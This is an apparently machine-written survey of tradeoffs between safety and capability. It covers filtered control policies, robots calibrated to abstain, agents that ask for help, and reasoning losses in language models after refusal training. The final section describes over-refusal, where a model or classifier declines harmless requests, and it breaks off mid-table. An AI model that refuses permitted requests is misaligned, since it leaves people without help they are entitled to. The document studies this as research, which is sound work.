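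In patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, the filter raised one algorithm's time in range from 81.5% to 95.1% and cut its risk index from 4.9 to 2.1. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight algorithms and lowered it slightly for the other two. In patients without a pump, time in range also improved, but glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms.

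The safety filter therefore mostly increased capability on unfamiliar patients. It had an advantage over the original policy because its forecasts adapt to each patient's recent readings. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that levels fell too low, then recommended food that pushed them up again. The forecasting filter could also fail if its predictions were wrong, for instance after a meal the patient did not report.

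Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, prove a limit on how much return a filter can take away. Let π be the original policy and π′ the filtered one. Then

J(π′) ≥ J(π) − (√2 γε / (1 − γ)²) √δ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the two policies act in a given state, and δ is an upper limit on it across all states. ε is the largest amount by which any action can be better or worse than the original policy's average in the same state.

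The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions differ by at most √(δ/2). It then uses the performance difference lemma to show that the returns differ by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times that amount, and multiplying the two gives the bound. If the filter intervenes more strongly and δ quadruples, the possible loss doubles.

The actual loss doesn't necessarily double too. If a car is heading for a wall, steering it away may require a large change to the policy's action, and so a large δ, but it raises the return if crashes are penalised. The lemma in the proof limits the difference between the returns in both directions, so it allows a gain as large as the largest loss it allows.

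The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, even though the entire discounted return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range of actions and the filter always picks one exact action, the divergence is infinite and the bound does not rule out any loss.

Jun and Joa tested three filters on a simulated car that could park in any of four places. A wall blocked the manoeuvres that the policy initially preferred in one layout but not in the other. The table gives the results with a two-second lookahead.

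| Filter | Open layout: parked | Open layout: return | Blocked layout: parked | Blocked layout: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy's preferred manoeuvre | 50 of 50 | 382 | 0 of 50 | 213 |
| Filters four manoeuvres separately and picks one | 17 of 50 | 345 | 0 of 50 | 271 |
| Considers all four manoeuvres together | 49 of 50 | 360 | 50 of 50 | 366 |

None of the filtered cars hit anything. With the first filter, the car parked every time in the open layout but never in the blocked one, where it stopped near the wall because it could not switch to another parking place. Tested only in the open layout, this filter would have rated the best of the three. It limited the car more in the blocked layout because it was poorly designed, since with the third filter the car was just as safe and parked there every time.

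Jun and Joa measured the original policy's return of 528 without obstacles, so the gap between 528 and 366 includes the effect of the longer routes any car would need to take around them. To find the return lost to the filter, they would have to run the unfiltered policy among the same obstacles, where it crashed in both episodes they illustrate.

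## Robots that decline to act when unsure

A safety filter like those Jun and Joa tested replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. A robot can also abstain, which means doing nothing, handing over to a person or switching to a fallback known to be safe. In a typical design, a separate program predicts the risk of the next action, and the robot acts only if that risk is below a threshold. Capability is the share of tasks the robot completes, and safety is a low rate of harmful actions. A lower threshold prevents more harm but makes the robot abstain more often.

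### Setting the threshold

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, chooses such a threshold from data and guarantees a limit on average harm. Suppose developers want the robot to cause harm in at most 5% of decisions. They would proceed as follows:

1. Collect n calibration decisions that played no part in training the risk predictor. For each one, record the predicted risk and whether the action caused harm.
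2. For each possible threshold, count the decisions, k, in which the robot would have acted and caused harm.
3. Add one imaginary harmful decision and calculate (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result is at most 5%.

With 375 calibration decisions, k can be at most 17, because 18/376 is 4.8% and 19/376 is 5.1%. Both fractions add one imaginary case to k and to the number of decisions, to allow for the worst outcome of the next decision.

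In general, let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on case i when the system's caution is set to λ, let B be the largest possible loss, and let α be the target. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. This holds however bad the risk predictor is. A poor predictor makes the robot abstain more, but doesn't raise the limit on harm.

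The proof requires that the loss never rise as caution increases and that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule keeps below α.

A change in conditions breaks exchangeability. If the calibration cases are independent draws from a distribution P and the new case comes from Q, the expected loss can rise to α + B × TV(P, Q). TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under P and Q. If a tenth of decisions now come from situations that never occurred during calibration, a 5% limit on harm becomes a 15% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a looser bound that covers more general cases. They also show how to restore the original limit by giving more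 weight to calibration cases that have become more common. This requires knowing or estimating how the frequencies changed, and it can't help with situations missing from the calibration data.

### BOKBO's design

*BOKBO*, short for "Best of K Bad Options" (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to simulated robots that pick up and place groceries. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposes an action. The system adds random noise to produce several candidates, usually eight, and selects the one with the best score. Earlier systems of this kind carry out the top-scoring candidate even when every candidate is unsafe.

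BOKBO adds a small neural network that uses the images, the robot's pose, the proposed movement and the task to predict whether the chosen action will cause a safety violation. The robot abstains if the predicted risk is above the calibrated threshold. A violation nearly always means pressing too hard on an object. Each object has its own force limit, based on expert demonstrations. A single limit of 50 newtons would have counted 45% of candidate actions as violations, because even experts regularly press harder than that on some objects. The separate limits reduced the figure to 8.6%.

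Disagreement among the candidates would have been a simpler signal for when to abstain, but it turned out to be useless. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise the system had added and practically none with violations, because the added noise was what made the candidates differ.

Tightening the limit on violations sharply reduced how often the robot acted. It acted on 97% of decisions with a 10% limit, 78% with a 5% limit, and none with a 1% limit. The robot never acted under the 1% limit because the tests used only 75 calibration decisions, so the imaginary harmful case alone contributed 1/76, or 1.3%, which is already above the limit. More calibration data would let the robot act under a stricter limit without making it more skilled.

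The mathematical guarantee is weaker than Singh and colleagues state. They describe it as a limit on the percentage of the robot's actions that cause violations, but their rule limits violations as a percentage of all decisions, including those where the robot declines to act. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit across all decisions allows violations in 6.4% of its actions. Conformal risk control doesn't directly apply to the violation rate among actions, because that rate can fall as the robot becomes less cautious. For example, if a robot acts once and causes a violation, its rate is 100%, but nine more actions without violations would lower it to 10%.

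*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two fixes for such cases. The first replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at any equal or greater level of caution, which preserves the guarantee but can make the system too cautious. The second applies the same correction to the average loss, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity.

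### What happened when conditions changed

Singh and colleagues also measured violations among executed actions directly. They repeatedly split their data at random into training, calibration and test sets, and the table gives the median results for a 5% limit.

| Test conditions | Decisions acted on | Task success | Violations among actions taken | Splits within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
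| Same as calibration | 78% | 70% | 2.7% | 86% |
| Different objects | 69% | 61% | 3.8% | 78% |
| Higher temperature (a difficulty setting) | 71% | 62% | 4.1% | 81% |
| Different family of tasks | 72% | 66% | 4.4% | 79% |
| More noise than in calibration | 84% | 59% | 8.7% | 34% |

Even in normal conditions, 14% of splits exceeded the limit. This is compatible with conformal risk control, which limits the average over many calibration sets but does not guarantee that any single robot stays within the limit. In ten simulated deployments, each with its own calibration, the violation rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%.

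With different objects, the robot acted and succeeded less often, while median violations stayed below 5%. Staying safe may have reduced its capability more with these objects, but they may also simply have been harder to handle, and Singh and colleagues give no results on them for a robot without abstention.

It is also unclear how much capability the robot loses by abstaining in normal conditions. The table gives a success rate of 70% with abstention, compared with 68% without it, but a robot can't complete a task by declining it. If the 70% refers only to attempted tasks, the robot completed about 55% of all tasks (0.78 × 0.70), 13 points fewer than without abstention, and about 42% with different objects. This reading doesn't fit all the results, however. An ideal robot that abstained only before violations would act on 91% of decisions and so could succeed in at most 75% of its attempts,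 but the paper reports 83%. The share of decisions acted on is therefore the more reliable measure of lost capability.

When noise rose to 0.25, above the maximum of 0.20 in the predictor's training, the robot acted more often and violations more than tripled. The rule for setting the threshold had not changed, so the robot could act more often only because the predictor was giving more actions low risk scores. An operator who watched only how often the robot abstained would have seen what looked like an improvement. The protection faded, but how much is uncertain without a violation figure for an unprotected robot at the same noise level.

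Protection weakened gradually as noise increased, with median violations of 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. A small increase did little damage, but a larger one pushed violations over the limit. Across different kinds of change, size is a poor guide to harm, since a modest increase in noise did more harm than a whole new set of objects. Abstention protects against a change only if the predictor gives higher risk scores when the change occurs.

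Developers can calibrate over a wider range of conditions than they expect to encounter, as Singh and colleagues recommend for noise. They can also set a separate threshold for each task. In a larger test, a single threshold kept violations within the limit for the ketchup task in only 71% of splits, because easier tasks brought down the average. With separate thresholds, every task stayed within the limit in at least 93% of splits, but the robot acted on 74% of decisions, down from 80%. Separate thresholds need calibration data for every task, so they cannot help with an unanticipated task. The violation rate for the ketchup task was 9.4% when the predictor's training data excluded that task, compared with 6.1% when the data included it.

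### When the robot's movements change what it sees

Calibration can also fail in a familiar room, because a robot's route determines what its cameras see. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A neural network draws a box around each obstacle it detects, and the robot avoids the boxes and any space it has not yet seen. To allow for errors, the system enlarges the boxes by a margin based on conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises.

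Dixit and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the margin from 400 simulated rooms. Both were designed to limit misdetections, in which the robot mistakes part of an obstacle for free space, to 15%. Averaging the errors over viewing positions gave a margin of 5 cm. Requiring the boxes to cover the visible obstacles from each of 2,000 sampled positions gave 75 cm.

The average is valid only if the robot visits positions in the same proportions as the calibration data, but the planner determines where it goes. With the 5 cm margin, the robot misdetected obstacles in 54% of trials. Dixit and colleagues then changed only the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal, making it ten times larger. In the same rooms and with the same neural network, the misdetection rate rose to 64%. With the 75 cm margin, the rate rose from 0% to 2%, still far below the target.

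With the small margin, collisions fell from 14% to 2% after the planner change, so the new routes were safer even though misdetections increased. A real robot tested in 30 room layouts collided in half of its trials with the small margin and was safe in 90% with the large margin.

The large margin slightly reduced how often the simulated robot reached its goal. Its effect should depend on how crowded the room is. A 75 cm margin hardly matters in an open room, but it initially makes the robot treat any gap narrower than 1.5 metres between two chairs as blocked. The robot can find some of these gaps passable after looking from other positions, because it treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. The margin is another constraint that can have little effect in easy conditions and restrict the robot in harder ones, though the experiments do not measure how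 success varies with the width of the gaps. The guarantee covers new routes through the same kinds of room, with obstacles that don't move.

### How often an agent must ask for help

A robot that abstains leaves its task unfinished unless somebody takes over. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a human mentor what to do. Training alone can't settle every question. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't know whether breaking a vase matters. Constant supervision would need too many people, so the agent has to decide when to ask.

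Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent cannot always avoid catastrophe while rarely asking a mentor for help. They assume "local generalization", meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Even so, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor never would.

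Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, and in each group one of two actions is safe, with no pattern across groups. An agent faces a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, so it must guess in at least 9,000 groups. If half the guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. In the paper's construction with L = 1, each wrong decision carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

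The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Formally, the set of possible mentor policies must have finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of complexity. Finite VC dimension, another such measure, is enough if an adversary can't choose the inputs too precisely. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. Before acting, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering, and asks for help if that situation is too different from the current one. As the number of decisions grows, the share on which it asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

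The share of questions may shrink very slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound on this share. The bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows this factor without the constants that multiply it.

| Features | After 1 million decisions | After 1 billion decisions |
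|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

One of the omitted constants grows with Dⁿ, where n is the number of features and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. If a shift makes the situations more varied and doubles D, this part of the bound doubles for one feature and grows 1,024-fold for ten. The need for help could therefore rise steeply, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that this must happen.

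The same paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Both proofs require the agent to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut calls unrealistic. He describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than random at choosing the levels on which to call for help.

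### When nobody can help

The theorems also assume that the mentor always answers. Many agents may need help at once, as when requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote workers during the San Francisco blackout. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects that commercial pressure will lead some to do so.

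Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore studied an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can do unlimited damage, and its value changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm experiments within a trusted region around familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Compared with the best possible choices, its expected loss over T decisions has two parts. One comes from learning inside the region and shrinks as a share of T. The other is at most

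T × (probability that a situation lies outside the region).

Suppose each decision is worth at most one point and a robot abstains in unfamiliar situations. If 2% of situations are unfamiliar, it gives up at most 2 points per 100 decisions. If conditions change and that share rises to 60%, it can lose up to 60 points. The robot never observes what acting would have earned, so it cannot learn that it was too cautious.

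Liaw and Plaut prove that in the extreme case, where every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks towards zero. Acting might earn a reward of 1 every time or be disastrous every time, and the agent can find out only by acting. When situations come from a fixed distribution, their algorithm's average loss does shrink towards zero. These results assume that abstaining is harmless, which would not be true if a surgical robot stopped halfway through an operation.

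## Reasoning scores of language models after safety training

Safety training can weaken a language model's skills because it adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for mathematics, programming and everything else. A robot that declines a task, by contrast, still has the skill to perform it. Researchers measure the loss in language models as the drop in benchmark scores after safety training.

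The mathematics benchmarks range in difficulty from GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, to OlympiadBench and AIME24, which have competition problems. MATH and its 500-question sample, MATH500, fall in between. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPQA has doctoral-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

Researchers first noticed the loss in instruction-trained models. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported small drops in performance on language tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first broad study, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF.

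### The Safety Tax study

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models were s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model, each with 32 billion parameters. All three started as the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, and learned to reason through further training.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model with five passes through 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets of harmful questions and refusals. Each refusal comes right after a fixed, short thought in DirectRefusal, and after a long chain of thought in SafeChain. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, according to an automated judge. The table shows the results for s1.1.

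| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain stopped about half of the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points. The model lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point by which SafeChain reduced harmful answers, and 0.52 for each point by which DirectRefusal did. These figures don't trace a tradeoff curve, because the two datasets are different methods rather than two settings of one.

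The results also depended on the model, as GPQA shows.

| Model | GPQA: before | SafeChain | DirectRefusal | Harmful score: before | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 41.4% | 34.9% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest it lost less because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's chains of thought, so the text resembled what the smaller model would have written. But the smaller model's harmful score also fell much less than s1.1's, so the training may have changed the smaller model less.

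A plausible reason for the damage from DirectRefusal is that it repeatedly trains a reasoning model to stop thinking after a few words, and the model could then do the same on mathematics problems. The study did not test this explanation.

### Rewriting safety data in the model's own style

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether unfamiliar wording causes the drop in reasoning scores. The model rewrites each safety example in its own words before it is trained on it. A filter rejects rewrites that ramble or comment on the task and restores the original text. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The reasoning score is the average of four benchmarks, and the safety score is the average share of safe answers on three.

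| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal but only 20% of the loss from STAR-1. In another test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This supports the unfamiliar-wording explanation, although rewriting may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's very short thoughts.

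Some of the recovery in reasoning came with a drop in safety. After training on DirectRefusal, the model responded safely to 98.8% of prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers with the original text, but to only 91.2% with the rewritten text. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of safe responses fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

In one variant, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. With rewritten data, safety reached 98.7% and reasoning was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training, so a model can become much safer with no measured loss of reasoning on these tests. The matching run on original data is a poor comparison because all three safety scores were unchanged, so the model evidently learned nothing from it.

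Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that models may need very little training to start refusing. This fits the "shallow alignment hypothesis" in *EvalSafetyGap*, which proposes that some safety training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning.

The measured drop in reasoning scores also depends on the testing procedure. Huang and colleagues and the rewriting study both trained the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1 on DirectRefusal, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. Scores on MATH500 fell by 43 points in Huang and colleagues' tests and by 18 in the rewriting study. The rewriting study limited each response to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have affected the scores before and after training differently.

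### Removing the harmful part of each training step

Each training step calculates a gradient, which shows how to change a model's parameters to improve its performance on the current examples. A change that improves safety may make reasoning worse, so several methods try to remove only the part of the change that harms reasoning.

The method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compares the safety gradient g_s with a gradient g_r for reasoning problems. If their inner product is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces g_s with

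g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

Suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3, so the method removes the part of g_s that lies along g_r, leaving (0, 4). If g_s were (3, 4), the safety step would also help reasoning, so the method would not change it.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun and colleagues, describes a method called OGPSA, which removes the part of each safety training update that would affect general skills, whether it would harm or help them. OGPSA uses a few hundred examples to estimate which directions of change to the model affect those skills. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, while OGPSA lowered it only to 63.0%. OGPSA improved safety slightly less, scoring 87.4% on one test of harmful requests, compared with 90.5% for ordinary training.

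*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* describes a third method, NSPO, which keeps each layer's output on general tasks unchanged. If W is a layer's weight matrix and K contains the inputs it receives on those tasks, NSPO allows only changes Δ to W for which ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK.

NSPO cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its scores on three mathematics tests rose slightly. Another method, W-DOOR, also reached 0.5% but lowered the MATH score from 74.8% to 37.2%. Reaching 0.5% therefore did not require such a large loss in mathematics.

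These methods protect only the skills needed for their reference examples. Suppose a layer has two inputs with weights 2 and 3, and the second input is always zero in the reference examples. NSPO can then change the second weight from 3 to −2 without changing the layer's output on any of those examples. But on an unfamiliar task where both inputs equal 1, the output falls from 5 to 0.

Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary safety training cut the model's score on short factual questions from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score was 1.9% with reference examples about helpfulness alone and 3.2% with examples about truthfulness. The researchers warn that their mathematical result holds only for small steps and the chosen reference examples.

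Protecting more of a model's skills limits how much safety training can change the model. Increasing NSPO's reference set from 500 to 2,000 examples improved general ability but reduced safety.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own answers, rewarding those that pass a check. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one.

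*SAVeR²* extends this approach to safety with four rewards: for judging whether a request is harmful, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful advice. Another language model assigns these rewards, so they are less reliable than checking the answer to a sum. Training mixes harmful requests with mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems.

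For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on five general benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The score on one of the five, a demanding programming test called LiveCodeBench, fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average on the general benchmarks rose by half a point.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much reasoning ability safety training removes, because the training data also included reasoning problems. Gains from training on those problems could hide losses from safety training. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score by a further 3.6 points, and leaving out the gradient correction lowered it by 1.2. A better baseline would be a model trained on the same reasoning problems but without safety training.

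Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used verifiable rewards to prevent the problem. They asked whether a model that is already safe stays safe when it learns to reason. In their theory, a model answers a prompt by choosing among possible paths, and training multiplies each path's probability by exp(g/β), where g is the path's chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

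Suppose half the probability is on unsafe paths that succeed and half is on safe paths that fail. With β = 1, the share of successful paths rises to 73%, so safety falls from 50% to 27%. If successful and unsuccessful paths are equally safe, training doesn't change safety.

Cho and colleagues found that models trained this way on mathematics or programming stayed as safe as before, or became safer, on five sets of harmful prompts. The s1.1 model instead learned to reason by imitating written solutions, and its harmful score rose by 44 points. Models that avoid that rise may need less safety training afterwards.

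### The geometric theory of the tax

Young's geometric theory includes a formula for the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability. The theory also offers a way to predict which skills will get worse. As before, α is the angle between the direction for safety and the direction for one skill, and B is the furthest that training can shift the model's representations.

For several skills, Young defines the tax rate as τ = ‖P_C v‖², where v is the safety direction and P_C v is the part of v in the space spanned by the skills. For a single skill, τ is cos² α. The largest safety gain that leaves every skill unchanged is B√(1 − τ).

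Suppose a developer wants to protect 25 unrelated skills, each with a tax rate of 0.02. Their rates add up to τ = 0.5, so the model can make only 71% of the largest possible safety gain without changing any of those skills. If the developer protected just one of them, the model could make 99% of that gain. This matches the NSPO results, where a larger reference set protected more ability but reduced safety.

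The theory assumes that models represent concepts linearly, that training makes small changes, and that skills change in proportion. It predicts the greatest losses for skills that overlap most with safety. Young suggests that reasoning suffers because it uses some of the same internal machinery as safety, but gives no measured angles to support this. He also notes that the theory's agreement with earlier experiments isn't evidence for it, since other theories would fit them too.

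You can't tell from the tax rate alone whether a skill will get worse, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a rate of 0.25, but the largest safety gain improves the skill at 60° and harms it at 120°. If the two directions coincide, the rate is 1 and safety and capability rise together under Young's formula, although he says a rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability.

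Another prediction is that accidental overlap shrinks as models get wider. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found no relation between model size and tax among 17 models, but it measured a different tax, extra refusals of sensitive cultural questions. Accuracy on the questions the models answered hadn't fallen.

### Whether harder tasks suffer more

A small, uniform weakness could do more damage on longer problems. Suppose safety training makes 2% of reasoning steps fail, and one failed step spoils the answer. The model would still get 90% of its previously correct five-step problems right, but only 36% of its fifty-step ones. If it had solved 94% of the short problems and 6% of the long ones, its scores would fall by 9 points on the short problems and 4 on the long ones. The drop in points would be smaller on the long problems, even though the model had lost a much larger share of those it used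 to solve.

The results published with NSPO allow a rough check. The table averages the losses over eight safety-training methods and excludes one that trained only for helpfulness.

| Test | Llama3-8B: score before | Average loss | Share of score lost | Qwen2.5-7B: score before | Average loss | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 8.2 points | 11% | 81.7% | 3.5 points | 4% |
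| MATH | 27.6% | 4.8 points | 17% | 74.8% | 8.5 points | 11% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7% | 1.2 points | 21% | 37.8% | 5.0 points | 13% |

Both models lost a larger share of their score as difficulty rose, but they did not lose more points. Two methods caused nearly all of the loss in Qwen. With the other six, the average score changed by less than half a point on each test, so there was almost no loss to compare.

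Programming scores follow a similar pattern in two of the three models in *SAVeR²*. Across seven kinds of safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 2.5 points on HumanEval, a fairly easy test, and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 and 2.7 points. The smallest model's average rose on both tests.

Harder tests often show a larger proportional loss, but the rewriting study is an exception. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 lost 38% of its score on grade-school GSM8K problems, 20% on MATH500 and 25% on AIME24, where the loss amounted to just two problems. The tests also differ in format, subject and how much similar material the models saw in training.

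### Whether unfamiliar tasks suffer more

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tested this question most closely in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with a LLaMA-7B model trained to follow instructions and applied four training methods that use judgements of good and bad answers. They then tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar data, measuring how often an automated judge rated an answer at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer.

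Their results allow a comparison of how much safety training lowers accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar instructions. If accuracy falls by 17 points from familiar to unfamiliar instructions for the trained model, and by 14 points for the starting model, the training lowered accuracy by 3 points more on the unfamiliar ones. A positive figure in the table means that training lowered accuracy more on unfamiliar instructions. The last three columns show how often each model answered harmful requests.

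| Method | Extra accuracy lost: new instructions | Extra accuracy lost: harder instructions | Harmful requests answered: familiar | New set 1 | New set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 17% | 58% | 91% |
| DPO | 0.5 points | −1.9 points | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| PPO | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 6% | 18% | 0.4% |
| KTO | −1.6 points | −5.9 points | 5% | 31% | 37% |
| ORPO | 1.9 points | 2.8 points | 7% | 39% | 50% |

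The extra loss of accuracy averaged almost exactly zero, but safety weakened much more. The KTO and ORPO models answered few of the familiar harmful requests but a third to a half of the new ones. All four models were still safer than the starting model on every set.

These figures are a limited test of safety training. The training data combined safety with general preferences, and the judge agreed with people on only 78% of accuracy ratings. The instructions also tested general helpfulness more than long reasoning.

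In the models that Sun and colleagues trained with ordinary methods, scores fell by an average of 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 8.5 points on AdvGLUE, which contains language questions altered to confuse models. These averages cover two models and three kinds of safety training. Scores for following ordinary instructions fell by 13.5 points, and there were no results for the unaltered AdvGLUE questions, so the larger drop on AdvGLUE may not mean that safety training reduces performance more on unusual inputs.

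Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows that unfamiliarity alone is a poor predictor of loss. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preferences about answers to questions on company filings, with no safety examples. In eight runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points at extracting details from a document and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. The preference data contained neither task. The model lost less accuracy at extraction even though it had never seen that format and had practised sorting in an earlier stage of training. Yuan suggests that sorting may have suffered because it required a one-label answer, while most of the preferred answers were long.

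Yuan's experiment also shows how scoring can make a model appear to lose capability when it hasn't. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62%. The model was writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and when Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

No published study appears to have measured directly whether safety training reduces reasoning more on unfamiliar problems. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after safety training on problems that differ only in familiarity, such as well-known competition questions and newly written ones of equal difficulty. They would need a similar matched test to separate the effect of difficulty. There is even less evidence from very large models. *SAVeR²* reports only one general benchmark, MMLU, alongside the safety results for its 671-billion-parameter model, and the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

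## Refusals and safety filters on unfamiliar requests

A language model can keep all of its reasoning ability after safety training, but it doesn't help someone whose request it declines. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a separate filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks requests and answers and can block them. Both the training and the filter can cause over-refusal, declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. In this section, capability means the share of harmless requests that get the model's full help, and safety means the share of harmful requests that don't get it.

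### Refusal as detection

Suppose a filter scores each request by how harmful it looks and declines those above a threshold, much as the abstaining robots declined risky actions. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another of equal width with a higher average. Measure scores in standard deviations from the harmless average, and let d be the distance between the two averages. With a threshold of t,

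missed harm = Φ(t − d) and over-refusal = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Holding missed harm at 1% requires t = d − 2.33, so the filter can only set a high threshold if the two groups lie far apart.

| Distance between the groups | Over-refusal with 1% missed harm | Over-refusal with 0.1% missed harm | Missed harm if the threshold stays at 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
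| 5 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1% |
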